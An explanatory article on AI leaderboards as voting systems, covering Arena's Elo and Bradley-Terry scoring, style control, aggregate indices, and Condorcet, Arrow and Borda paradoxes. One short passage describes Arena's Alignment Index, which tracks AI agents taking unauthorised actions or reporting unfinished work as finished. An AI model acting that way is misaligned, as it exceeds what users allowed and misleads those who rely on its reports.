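# AI Leaderboards as Voting Systems: Paradoxes, Gaming and Effects on Safety Evaluation

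## How AI leaderboards turn votes and test scores into rankings

An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models, usually the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. A single test or vote cannot settle which of two models is better, because one may write cleaner code while the other gets more dates right, and two people reading the same pair of answers can prefer different ones. Whoever runs a leaderboard therefore needs a rule for combining many judgements into one ranking, just as an election needs a rule for turning ballots into a result. Scholars have argued about the merits of election rules since the eighteenth century, and much of what they learned applies to leaderboards.

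Leaderboards come in two main designs. An arena is a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote, and software turns the votes into a ranking. The makers of a multi-benchmark aggregate instead run every model on the same set of tests, called benchmarks, and combine the scores.

### A battle on Arena

The largest arena is called Arena. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena before taking its present name. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer. The site then shows which models wrote them. Each comparison is called a battle.

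Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explained in *Chatbot Arena* that the site asks voters to choose between two answers rather than score them because thousands of strangers will not apply one grading scale consistently, but each can say which answer they prefer. Voters who cannot decide can keep chatting with both models until they prefer one, or press a button for "tie" or "both are bad".

Hiding the models' names keeps people from voting for a brand. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. A conversation can also reveal which model is answering, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out chats that mentioned a model or its maker by name.

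Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the site has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles since March 2026, and has counted the resulting votes since May. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. The votes also showed two biases unrelated to quality. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

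Arena ranks a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and lets developers test several unreleased variants under codenames before then, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). By 22 November 2026, its ranking for everyday chat was based on 9,241,799 votes about 427 models (Arena, 2026).

### From votes to scores

Arena needs a scoring method to turn its votes into a ranking. Its 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, so each pair would have only about a hundred votes even if Arena had spread them evenly. The votes are spread unevenly, and because Arena retires older models, many pairs have never been compared directly. The scoring method has to infer how those pairs would compare from other results. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should do well against C.

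Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, published the site's first ranking on 3 May 2023, about a week after its launch, and borrowed the Elo rating system from chess to compute it. Every competitor carries a score. If model A has score a and model B has score b, the predicted chance that A wins is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

After the battle, A's score moves by the gap between the result and the prediction:

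new a = a + K × (S − E)

S is 1 if A won, 0 if it lost and ½ for a tie. K sets how far one result can move a score. B loses whatever A gains. With K at 32, a value used in chess, a model earns 16 points for beating an equally rated opponent and about 24 for beating one rated 200 points higher.

The final ratings depend on the order of the battles. Suppose models A and B both start at 1000 and meet twice, each winning once. If A wins first, the ratings become 1016 and 984. B then gains about 17.5 points for its win because it was the lower-rated model, so it finishes about 3 points ahead of A despite having the same record. This sensitivity to order makes sense for chess players, whose recent games are better evidence of their strength because they improve and decline, but it only adds noise when a model stays the same.

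LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, reported considerable variability in its ratings in a December 2023 post, *Chatbot Arena*. Shuffling the battles into 1,000 random orders steadied the scores but produced confidence intervals that were too wide. The group also had no real need for a method that updates game by game. Chess ratings work that way partly so that people all over the world can compute them separately, whereas LMSYS had the entire record of battles in one place.

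So it moved to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons from 1952. Each competitor i has one fixed strength s(i), and the chance that i beats j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(i) − s(j))))

This is the Elo prediction in other units. One unit of s equals about 174 Elo points, and Arena still reports its estimates on the chess scale, which is why people go on speaking of Elo scores. The difference lies in the fitting. The software searches for the set of strengths that makes the whole record of votes most probable. That probability is the likelihood, the product over all battles of the chance that the model assigned to the actual winner:

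L(s) = ∏ P(winner beats loser)

In practice it is easier to maximise the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log L(s) = − Σ log(1 + e^(−(s(winner) − s(loser))))

The sum is the same whatever order the battles are in, so the two models with one win each get equal scores. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. The site shows some pairs of models far more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues divide each battle's term by the probability with which the site picked that pair. This stops the most frequent match-ups from dominating the fit.

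Bradley-Terry assumes that a model's strength stays fixed, but a company can alter a model without changing its name. LMSYS therefore began to list dated versions separately, and found that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152. Voters may have preferred the older version. LMSYS also considered that the gap might reflect a change in its users over the summer, or the fact that the older version was no longer on the site and had never faced the newer rivals.

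### What a lead is worth

Predicted win rates depend only on the differences between models' scores, so adding 1,000 points to every score would not change any prediction. A lead of about 56 points corresponds to a win rate of 58%, and a lead of 15 points to a win rate of about 52%.

On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's chat ranking with a score of 1527. Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1520, then Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder with 1512 each. A table that Arena published some days earlier, before Neon joined, includes the margins of error. The last column here applies the formula above to the scores in that earlier table.

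| Model | Score | Votes | Possible ranks | Predicted win rate of Gemini 4 Carbon against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 | 50.6% |
| Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 | 52.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 | 53.2% |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals, which the company computes with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking program. Arena uses these intervals to calculate each model's rank spread, the range of ranks it could hold. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is higher than its lower limit. Arena treats models with overlapping rank spreads as tied.

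By that standard, the first three places in the table were undecided. The ranges were much wider further down. A model from the Chinese company Moonshot stood 24th with 3,995 votes, but its true place could have been anywhere from 9th to 50th. A news story that a model has "climbed six places" may therefore be reporting only statistical noise. Even across a large gap, the lower-ranked model can win a fair share of battles. According to the formula, Gemini 4 Carbon would lose about one battle in four to the model in 254th place, which had a score of 1327.

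### From test scores to one number

An aggregate leaderboard starts from a grid with a row for every model and a column for every test. A prominent example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and the services that host them. Version 4.3, described in the company's *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, combines ten tests, including Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), SciCode (programming problems from the sciences) and Terminal-Bench (tasks on a computer's command line). A model's score on the index is the weighted average of its results on these tests.

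Somebody has to choose the tests and their weights, and these choices change often. Artificial Analysis announced version 4.2 on 4 September 2026 and version 4.3 on 7 September. Version 4.3 replaced the 𝜏³-Banking test with AutomationBench-AA and adopted a new edition of Terminal-Bench.

Averaging is only one way to turn a grid of test scores into a ranking. HELM, a suite of tests that Stanford University researchers released in 2022, originally ranked models by how many of their rivals they beat. The two methods give different rankings in an invented example with just three models and three tests.

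| Model | Coding | Science | Mathematics | Mean score | Mean win rate | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 66 | 54 | 64 | 83% | 5 |
| B | 70 | 64 | 79 | 71 | 67% | 4 |
| C | 61 | 50 | 51 | 54 | 0% | 0 |

The mean score is the plain average of a model's results. B comes first by this rule, thanks to its 25-point lead in mathematics.

A model's mean win rate is the share of rival models it beats on each test, averaged over all tests. Model A beats both rivals in coding, both in science and one of the two in mathematics, so its mean win rate is (100% + 100% + 50%) / 3, or about 83%, which puts it first.

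The last column uses the Borda count, a voting rule from eighteenth-century France. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it. If each test is a voter, A earns 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points out of a possible 6 (three tests times two rivals). That is 83%, the same as its mean win rate. Without ties, the mean win rate is always the Borda count divided by its maximum, so the two always rank models in the same order.

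Either A or B can reasonably be ranked first. Averaging counts a point in mathematics the same as a point in coding, which is hard to defend when one test is easy and the other very hard, or when scores are close together on one and spread out on the other. The mean win rate avoids that problem by using only the order of the models on each test, so A's 2-point lead in coding counts as much as B's 25-point lead in mathematics. Which lead matters more depends on what the reader wants the ranking for.

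### Who votes, and a few terms

In both designs, the models are the candidates. On an arena, each voter is a person with a particular prompt, since the same person may prefer one model for poetry and another for spreadsheets. Each ballot compares only two models. In an aggregate, the tests are the voters, and each test that all the models have taken amounts to a complete ballot that ranks every model.

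Arena's chat ranking draws on more than nine million votes, while the Intelligence Index has only ten voters if each test counts as one. Replacing a single test can therefore affect the index much more than a single visitor can affect Arena's ranking. Anyone can vote on Arena, whereas the makers of an aggregate index choose which tests to include.

In voting theory, a Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other candidate in a one-to-one majority vote. In the table above, A is the Condorcet winner because it beats B on two of the three tests and C on all three, even though B has the best average.

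A Condorcet winner does not always exist. Suppose one test ranks the models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three tests. This pattern is a cycle, and preferences that contain one are non-transitive.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the order of two candidates depend only on how voters compare those two, so whether C is running should not affect whether A ranks above B. It is one of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's theorem on the limits of voting rules, and the Borda count violates it.

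Clones, which are identical or nearly identical copies of a model entered as separate competitors, show how the Borda count can fail. If two copies of B are added to the table, each scoring slightly below the original on every test, A still beats B in coding and science, and B still beats A in mathematics. But the copies rank between B and A in mathematics, so B gains two more points than A. The count goes from 5–4 in A's favour to 10–9 in B's, even though the mean scores of A and B do not change.

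### The business of ranking

Arena began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. For its first months it was close to a hobby, and its choice of voting rule would have interested few people. Its first ranking covered votes from a single week in the spring of 2023, but by December of that year LMSYS had collected 130,000 votes.

The company that grew out of the project raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives customers detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. By June 2026 the service had brought annualized revenue to $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Customers pay for what they use, though, and Arena's chief executive acknowledged that the income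 is not recurring.

In October 2026, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, nearly double its January valuation, and said its annualized revenue was more than $100 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports that the site says it draws tens of millions of visitors a month, in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

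Arena sells AI Evaluations to businesses that use AI and to the laboratories that build it, so it earns money from companies whose models it ranks. In its October funding announcement, Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, and offered itself for the role. Its income from the companies it ranks gives outsiders a reason to look closely at its rules, though this does not in itself make a ranking wrong. Credit-rating agencies and auditors are also paid by the firms they examine. Arena has made outside scrutiny easier by publishing its ranking code and part of its data.

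Developers rely on the results before they release a model. LMArena told its users that their votes had already changed how laboratories train models, which ones they release and what they improve next. Chiang and colleagues noted in 2024 that leading developers widely cited the ranking. Businesses use independent evaluations to choose between models, and investors have valued the company that supplies them at several billion dollars.

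Since 8 October 2026 the site has also ranked models on safety. Its Alignment Index uses real sessions in which AI agents carry out tasks for users, and tracks failures such as taking unauthorised actions or reporting unfinished work as finished.

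## The view that a leaderboard measures one underlying quality

Many people who build leaderboards assume that each AI model has a single underlying quality, and that every vote or test score is a noisy measurement of it. Errors from careless votes or bad test questions should then cancel out as the measurements accumulate. Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS described Arena's method in these terms in 2024, giving each model a "true score" to be estimated from the votes.

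### Voting as a way of finding the truth

The idea is much older than AI. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet argued that a vote can establish a fact, such as whether a defendant is guilty. If voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. Suppose model A is better than model B and each voter has a 52% chance of picking A, which is equivalent to a 15-point lead on Arena. A majority of 1,001 voters will then favour A about 90% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 almost always.

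With three or more candidates, the majorities can form a cycle. Condorcet wanted the ranking most likely to be correct, but left his method for finding it obscure. The economist Peyton Young reconstructed it in a 1988 article, *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*. Assume that a true ranking exists and that each vote on a pair matches it with probability p. The probability of seeing the actual votes is then proportional to

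p^(votes that agree with the ranking) × (1 − p)^(votes that disagree)

If p, the probability that a vote favours the better model, is above one half, the best ranking is the one that agrees with the most votes. For example, if each pair gets 100 votes, and A beats B 60–40, B beats C 60–40, and C beats A 55–45, the ranking A > B > C agrees with 60 + 60 + 45 = 165 votes. The next best rankings, B > C > A and C > A > B, each agree with 155. If p is 60%, this ten-vote difference means the observed votes are (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58, times as probable under A > B > C as under either of the other two. Young's reconstruction therefore ranks A above C and treats C's narrow win as an error.

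The Bradley-Terry model applies the same reasoning but assumes, more realistically, that voters often misrank two models of similar strength and rarely misrank very unequal ones. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook *AI Measurement Science* covers Bradley-Terry alongside the statistical models that examiners use to infer a student's ability from test answers.

### Are the votes good readings?

Arena has some clear advantages as a measuring instrument. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among voters, points out that the voting is blind, a large public judges the same models for months, and many of those models are fixed versions. Rising standards should also distort a comparison of two answers less than a grade for one, because the voter applies the same standard to both answers.

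To check the crowd's votes against expert judgment, Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to judge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students judged the answers blind and checked facts with a search engine. The crowd agreed with individual experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the difference to ordinary users overlooking factual errors. Despite these oversights, the crowd still preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81% of its verdicts, compared with 87% to 89% of the experts'.

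This is decent support for treating votes as noisy readings, but the test was easy because GPT-4-Turbo was far ahead of both opponents. The models at the top of Arena today are a few points apart, so a small bias shared among voters could decide their order. More votes would not correct that bias. Condorcet's result requires independent errors, and a taste for long answers, for example, pushes many voters in the same direction.

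### How Arena estimates the scores

Arena's software chooses which models meet. Under the 2024 design, it favoured pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty, typically those with few votes. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between pairs to a given precision, while picking pairs at random needed 6,800. The difference was smaller for estimating the models' scores, at 16,400 votes against 17,200. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is simpler and typically gives every public model the same chance of appearing, with adjustments "for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". An Arena policy from April 2026 listed extra battles for new and leading models as an example of such adjustments. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% must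 involve only public models.

Arena still gives more weight to votes on rarer match-ups, using a method it improved in July 2025. If 1,000 votes compare A with B and 100 compare A with C, each vote in the smaller group counts ten times as much. Arena says this keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it uses. It also makes the scores less precise, because they depend more on a few voters, and Arena reported wider confidence intervals after the change.

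University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers at the university found Bradley-Terry accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. They warned that a new model could otherwise look stronger than it was. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results. The article came out in the same month as Arena's improved weights, so the criticism probably concerns the older version, though no weighting scheme can make up for votes a new model has not yet received.

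Until July 2025, Arena computed its intervals by bootstrapping: the software resampled the votes many times, refitted the scores each time and recorded how much they varied. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing. Chiang and colleagues had described a formula of this kind, known as the sandwich estimator:

variance of the scores = H⁻¹ G H⁻¹ / n

Here n is the number of votes, H measures how sharply the fit worsens as the scores move away from their best values, and G measures how much individual votes pull the scores in different directions. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of a score's variance, so halving it takes four times as many votes. In the table above, Gemini 4 Argon has about five times as many votes as Gemini 4 Carbon and half the margin. The textbook formula assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, while the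 sandwich formula works for large samples even if the model is wrong.

Recent accounts disagree on whether models with overlapping intervals share a rank. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a leaderboard that displays ties, which was the older practice. In November 2025, Arena gave every model its own rank, based on its score alone, and moved the ties into the separate rank spread. It calls the new order "the current best estimate of the true underlying ranking", which expresses the view that a leaderboard measures one underlying quality.

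### Separating style from substance

Voters may like a long, neatly formatted answer more than a short one that is more accurate. If the aim is to measure substance, that is a bias to estimate and remove. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(i) − s(j) + γz)))

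The new term z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the effect of that difference on votes. The software estimates γ together with the models' strengths. For length,

z = (length of i − length of j) / (length of i + length of j)

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments that models write in) give a z of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. Li and colleagues added similar terms for headers, bold text and lists.

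The ranking changed noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Length mattered much more than formatting. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival arena that also corrects for loading time.

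Li and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in this correction. They only observed which answers happened to be long, and longer answers can be better, as when a model sets out its reasoning step by step. Correcting for length may therefore remove some of the credit for quality. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dealt with formatting more directly in *SciArena*, an arena where researchers judge answers about scientific literature. They instructed the models to write plain text and used another model to make the formatting consistent before anyone voted.

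Clear layout helps readers, so it could count as part of a good answer, and no regression can settle whether it should. Li and colleagues conceded that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Whether to control for style can also depend on the task. In August 2025, Arena left style control off by default on its search leaderboard after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

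### A score for every prompt

A single score also averages over very different requests. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants the best model for SQL, a language for querying databases. SQL prompts made up 0.6% of Arena's total, so it would take about a million votes overall to collect the 3,000 to 5,000 needed for a stable SQL ranking.

Their alternative is to make every strength depend on the prompt. They took a small language model and replaced its final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a Bradley-Terry score for each of 130 AI models. They then trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. Given a prompt z, it predicts

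P(i beats j on z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(i, z) − s(j, z))))

Frick and colleagues tested the predictions on 41,507 votes held out of training. Arena's single ranking predicted these votes better than a constant guess, and the best prompt-specific version beat the single ranking by several times that margin. Some of the improvement may come from recognising easy prompts, on which any two models do about equally well. But the order of the models also changes with the prompt. The system rated o1-mini well above a May 2024 version of GPT-4o at arithmetic and well below it at writing a suspenseful horror story.

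They also built a router, which sends each prompt to whichever of 34 models the system ranks highest for it, and entered it on Arena. The best version took first place with a score of 1389, against 1364 for the strongest single model. A 25-point lead means winning only about 54% of battles, which suggests that someone who always used the top-ranked model would not have lost much, though a better router might gain more.

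Frick and colleagues can also combine the prompt-specific scores into one ranking. They predict the results for a chosen set of prompts and fit ordinary Bradley-Terry scores to those predictions. A few hundred prompts are enough. The ranking can still be read as a measure of overall quality, but a model's overall quality now depends on which prompts go into the average.

### Putting many tests on one scale

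The makers of some multi-benchmark aggregates also estimate a latent quality. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which borrows from item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each AI model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

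Without the slope, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with a test in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope shows how sharply the test separates models near that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model at 140 on the index should score 25% on ARC-AGI, and one at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, which has a gentler slope, the same models should score 39% and 59%.

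Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, and reports a 90% range for each model. As on Arena, only the differences between models are meaningful, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch doesn't have to choose weights for the tests, and it can compare two models even if they never took the same test.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted an earlier version of the method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. A single capability estimate for each model, combined only with each test's difficulty and slope, accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on tests with more than 25 results, and 81% on tests with more than 40. The capability estimates were also compared with data outside the fit, models'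 time horizons, meaning how long a task takes a human if the AI can complete it at a given success rate. They explained 85% of the variation in time horizons, while the median for a single test was 62%.

These figures are good evidence for a strong common factor, but they are less helpful for choosing between the current leaders, because the data span several generations of models, and GPT-5 beats GPT-4 at nearly everything. Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year on their scale and that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other. When models are that close, particular strengths can outweigh the common factor. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

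Ho and colleagues acknowledged that a single number cannot fully capture a model's abilities, but they used one for simplicity, to see whether it would be informative. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single number with four abilities. It cites Epoch's own analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, as a sign that scores contain more than one dimension.

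### What should happen if the view is right

If each model has one latent quality, cycles are noise. Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A wins 60% of its battles against B, and B wins 60% against C, the odds of 1.5 to 1 combine to 2.25 to 1, so A should win about 69% against C. C might lead A by luck in a small sample, but more votes should make the cycle disappear. In an appendix to their paper, Chiang and colleagues allow for real cycles by offering an alternative score, averaged over chains of comparisons, that remains statistically valid when such cycles exist.

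The model pool should also stop mattering as data accumulate. The difference in strength between A and B is the same whether or not C is on the site, so C's battles can only make the estimate of that difference more precise. Arena relies on this when it keeps using battles against models it has retired.

Fresh votes should likewise remove the effects of selection. When a developer tests several variants in private and releases the one with the highest score, that score partly reflects luck, which does not carry over to new votes. Since September 2025, Arena has therefore marked the score of a model it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release.

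### When voters want different things

The main objection is that there may be no single quality to measure. Haghtalab and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry model is the wrong model of people's votes because some people want brevity and others thoroughness, or some put safety first and others creativity. Their example has six AI models, a to f, and two imaginary groups of voters. In the first group, 60% rank the models from a down to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. In the second, voters are split among ten rankings, and everyone's favourite is a, b or c.

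In both publics, the model earlier in the alphabet wins every pairing 60–40, so Arena's method would rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f. Anyone in the second public who tries the top three will find a favourite among them, but 40% of people in the first will find only the three models they like least.

A defender of measurement can point out that we could at least detect a problem from the votes in this example. If each model beats the next one 60–40, Bradley-Terry predicts that a beats f about 88% of the time, not 60%. With enough votes the mismatch would be obvious, although we could not tell from pairwise totals alone which of the two publics had produced it.

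Chiang and colleagues had already allowed for the possibility that their statistical model is wrong. In that case, their scores are still the best-fitting summary of the votes, and the sandwich intervals correctly describe the uncertainty in that summary. But a precise average of opposed tastes may describe nobody's preferences. The more substantial reply is to measure narrower things. Arena has separate rankings for expert prompts and for eight occupational fields, and Prompt-to-Leaderboard ranks models for each individual prompt. Narrower rankings help when people disagree because they are asking for different things, but not when two people type the same words and only one of them wants a short answer.

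## The view that a leaderboard is an election

People who see leaderboards as elections think that voters disagree because they want different things, and that tests rank models differently because they reward different things. For example, one voter may prefer a short answer and another a long one without either making a mistake. On this view, more data shows the disagreement more clearly but does not settle it, and choosing a rule for combining votes means deciding how much each preference counts.

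Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this view may fit better than the search for a true ranking when voters differ in their values or priorities. Finding the scores that make the votes most probable suits voters who are all judging the same fact. For voters who differ, the paper argues, it may be better to choose a rule for its properties, such as never overruling a unanimous vote. Voting theorists call these properties axioms.

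Tests can disagree in the same way. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied HELM's results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. HELM records each model's accuracy, but also how long it takes and how much text it writes. These are the results of three models in formal logic:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
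| Time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Length of answer | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. A longer exam would measure all three more precisely, but it would probably not remove the cycle, because speed is a separate property from accuracy, not a noisy measurement of it. Someone who sees a leaderboard as a measurement can fairly reply that most people don't mean speed or brevity when they talk about a model's quality.

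### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid such trouble. While still a graduate student, he proved that none can if it must also meet a few modest-looking conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of voters' rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
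- **Weak Pareto:** if every voter ranks A above B, so does the result.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no voter whose strict preferences the result always follows.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of A and B in the result depends only on how voters rank A against B.

With three or more candidates, no voting rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair fails only the social ordering condition, because the majorities can form a cycle. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates independence.

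Arrow's theorem does not show that every leaderboard is arbitrary. It proves that every rule breaks a condition for some possible set of ballots, but such ballots may be rare in practice. The philosopher Susan Hurley also questioned whether the theorem applies when the "voters" are criteria. Unlike a person, a criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way, so it seems odd to demand a rule that could handle every other ranking. This objection is weaker for leaderboards, because the makers of an index keep the same rule as new models arrive, without knowing how the tests will rank them.

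Independence is the most disputed condition. The political scientist Gerry Mackie pointed out that it excludes some information that seems relevant. In the American presidential election of 2000, it would require the public's ranking of Gore against Bush to ignore what voters thought of Nader, who was also on the ballot. A voter who puts several candidates between A and B may care more about the difference than one who ranks A and B next to each other. Iain McLean defended independence, arguing that voters can grossly manipulate rules that lack it.

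Arrow's theorem assumes that voters submit only a ranking, so it does not cover rules that use numerical scores. A plain average of test scores meets all five of his conditions when they are adapted to scores. In the invented table of three models in the first section, B averages 71 and A averages 64 whether or not C is included. But averaging assumes that points on different tests are comparable. Amartya Sen showed that without this assumption, the impossibility holds even when voters submit numerical scores.

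Someone who doubts that the tests are comparable may rescale the scores, for instance by giving the worst model on each test 0 and the best 100. But then the order of A and B can again depend on whether C is included. In the same table, A scored 72, 66 and 54, B scored 70, 64 and 79, and C scored 61, 50 and 51. After rescaling, B averages 90 and A averages 70. Without C, the better of A and B on each test gets 100 and the other gets 0, so A, which beats B on two of the three tests, leads by 67 to 33.

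Another way around Arrow's theorem is to have voters give grades such as "good" and "poor". A rule that ranks candidates by their median grade can meet all of Arrow's conditions, adapted to grades, but voters must mean roughly the same thing by "good". Arena avoids this requirement by asking voters for comparisons instead of grades.

### Five voters and three models

The winner of an election can depend on the voting rule, as it does when three voters rank the models A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

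In pairwise votes, A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 3 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by 5 to 0. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second:

A = 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6

B = 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7

C = 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

B wins. If C withdraws, each ballot is worth one point and A beats B by 3 to 2, although no voter has changed their ranking of A and B.

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, so suppose that every voter judges every pair once. A then wins 60% of its battles against B and 60% against C, and B wins all of its battles against C. To find the best-fitting scores, set the slope of the log-likelihood to zero. For each model, this gives the condition

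sum of predicted win rates = sum of actual win rates

The actual sums are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for B, and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for C. If we fix A's score at 0, the only solution is about 0.305 for B and −1.241 for C. On Arena's scale, B is 53 points above A and C is 216 points below it.

| Pair | Actual win rate of the first model | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
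| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The fit ranks B above A, even though A won more of their battles. C's score has to be far below B's because C lost to B 5–0. If A were above B, it would be even further above C, and the two votes for C over A would be extremely improbable. Moving A below B makes the whole record more probable. Without C, A leads B by 70 points.

This is not a sampling error, because more votes in the same proportions would leave the scores unchanged. Young's reconstruction of Condorcet's method also assumes that a true ranking exists, but it chooses A, B, C, which agrees with 11 of the 15 pairwise votes, over B, A, C, which agrees with 10. The two methods choose different winners because they make different assumptions about how voters make mistakes, so assuming a true ranking is not enough to determine the winner.

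B's victory is defensible because all five voters rank B first or second, while two rank A last. If A has a style that most people love but many others cannot stand, B may be the better recommendation for a stranger. Someone who thinks the majority should decide will still prefer A.

### Why Bradley-Terry follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitted Bradley-Terry scores always rank options in the same order as the Borda count, as they do in this example. Both methods order the options by their average win rates against all the others. The researchers were studying how developers train chatbots on human feedback, which commonly involves fitting the Bradley-Terry model to people's choices between answers.

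Suppose the fit gives B a higher score than A. It then predicts that B does better than A against every third model and wins more than half of its battles with A, so B's predicted win rates add up to more than A's. By the condition above, the predicted and actual sums are equal, so B must also have the higher average win rate in the data.

The result holds if every pair of options is equally likely to be compared, there are enough votes for the observed win rates to match the true ones, and each option can receive any score. Arena roughly satisfies the last condition, although it also estimates the effects of factors such as style. Its weights correct for uneven pairings only where two models have been compared, so Arena's ranking should follow the Borda count closely but not perfectly.

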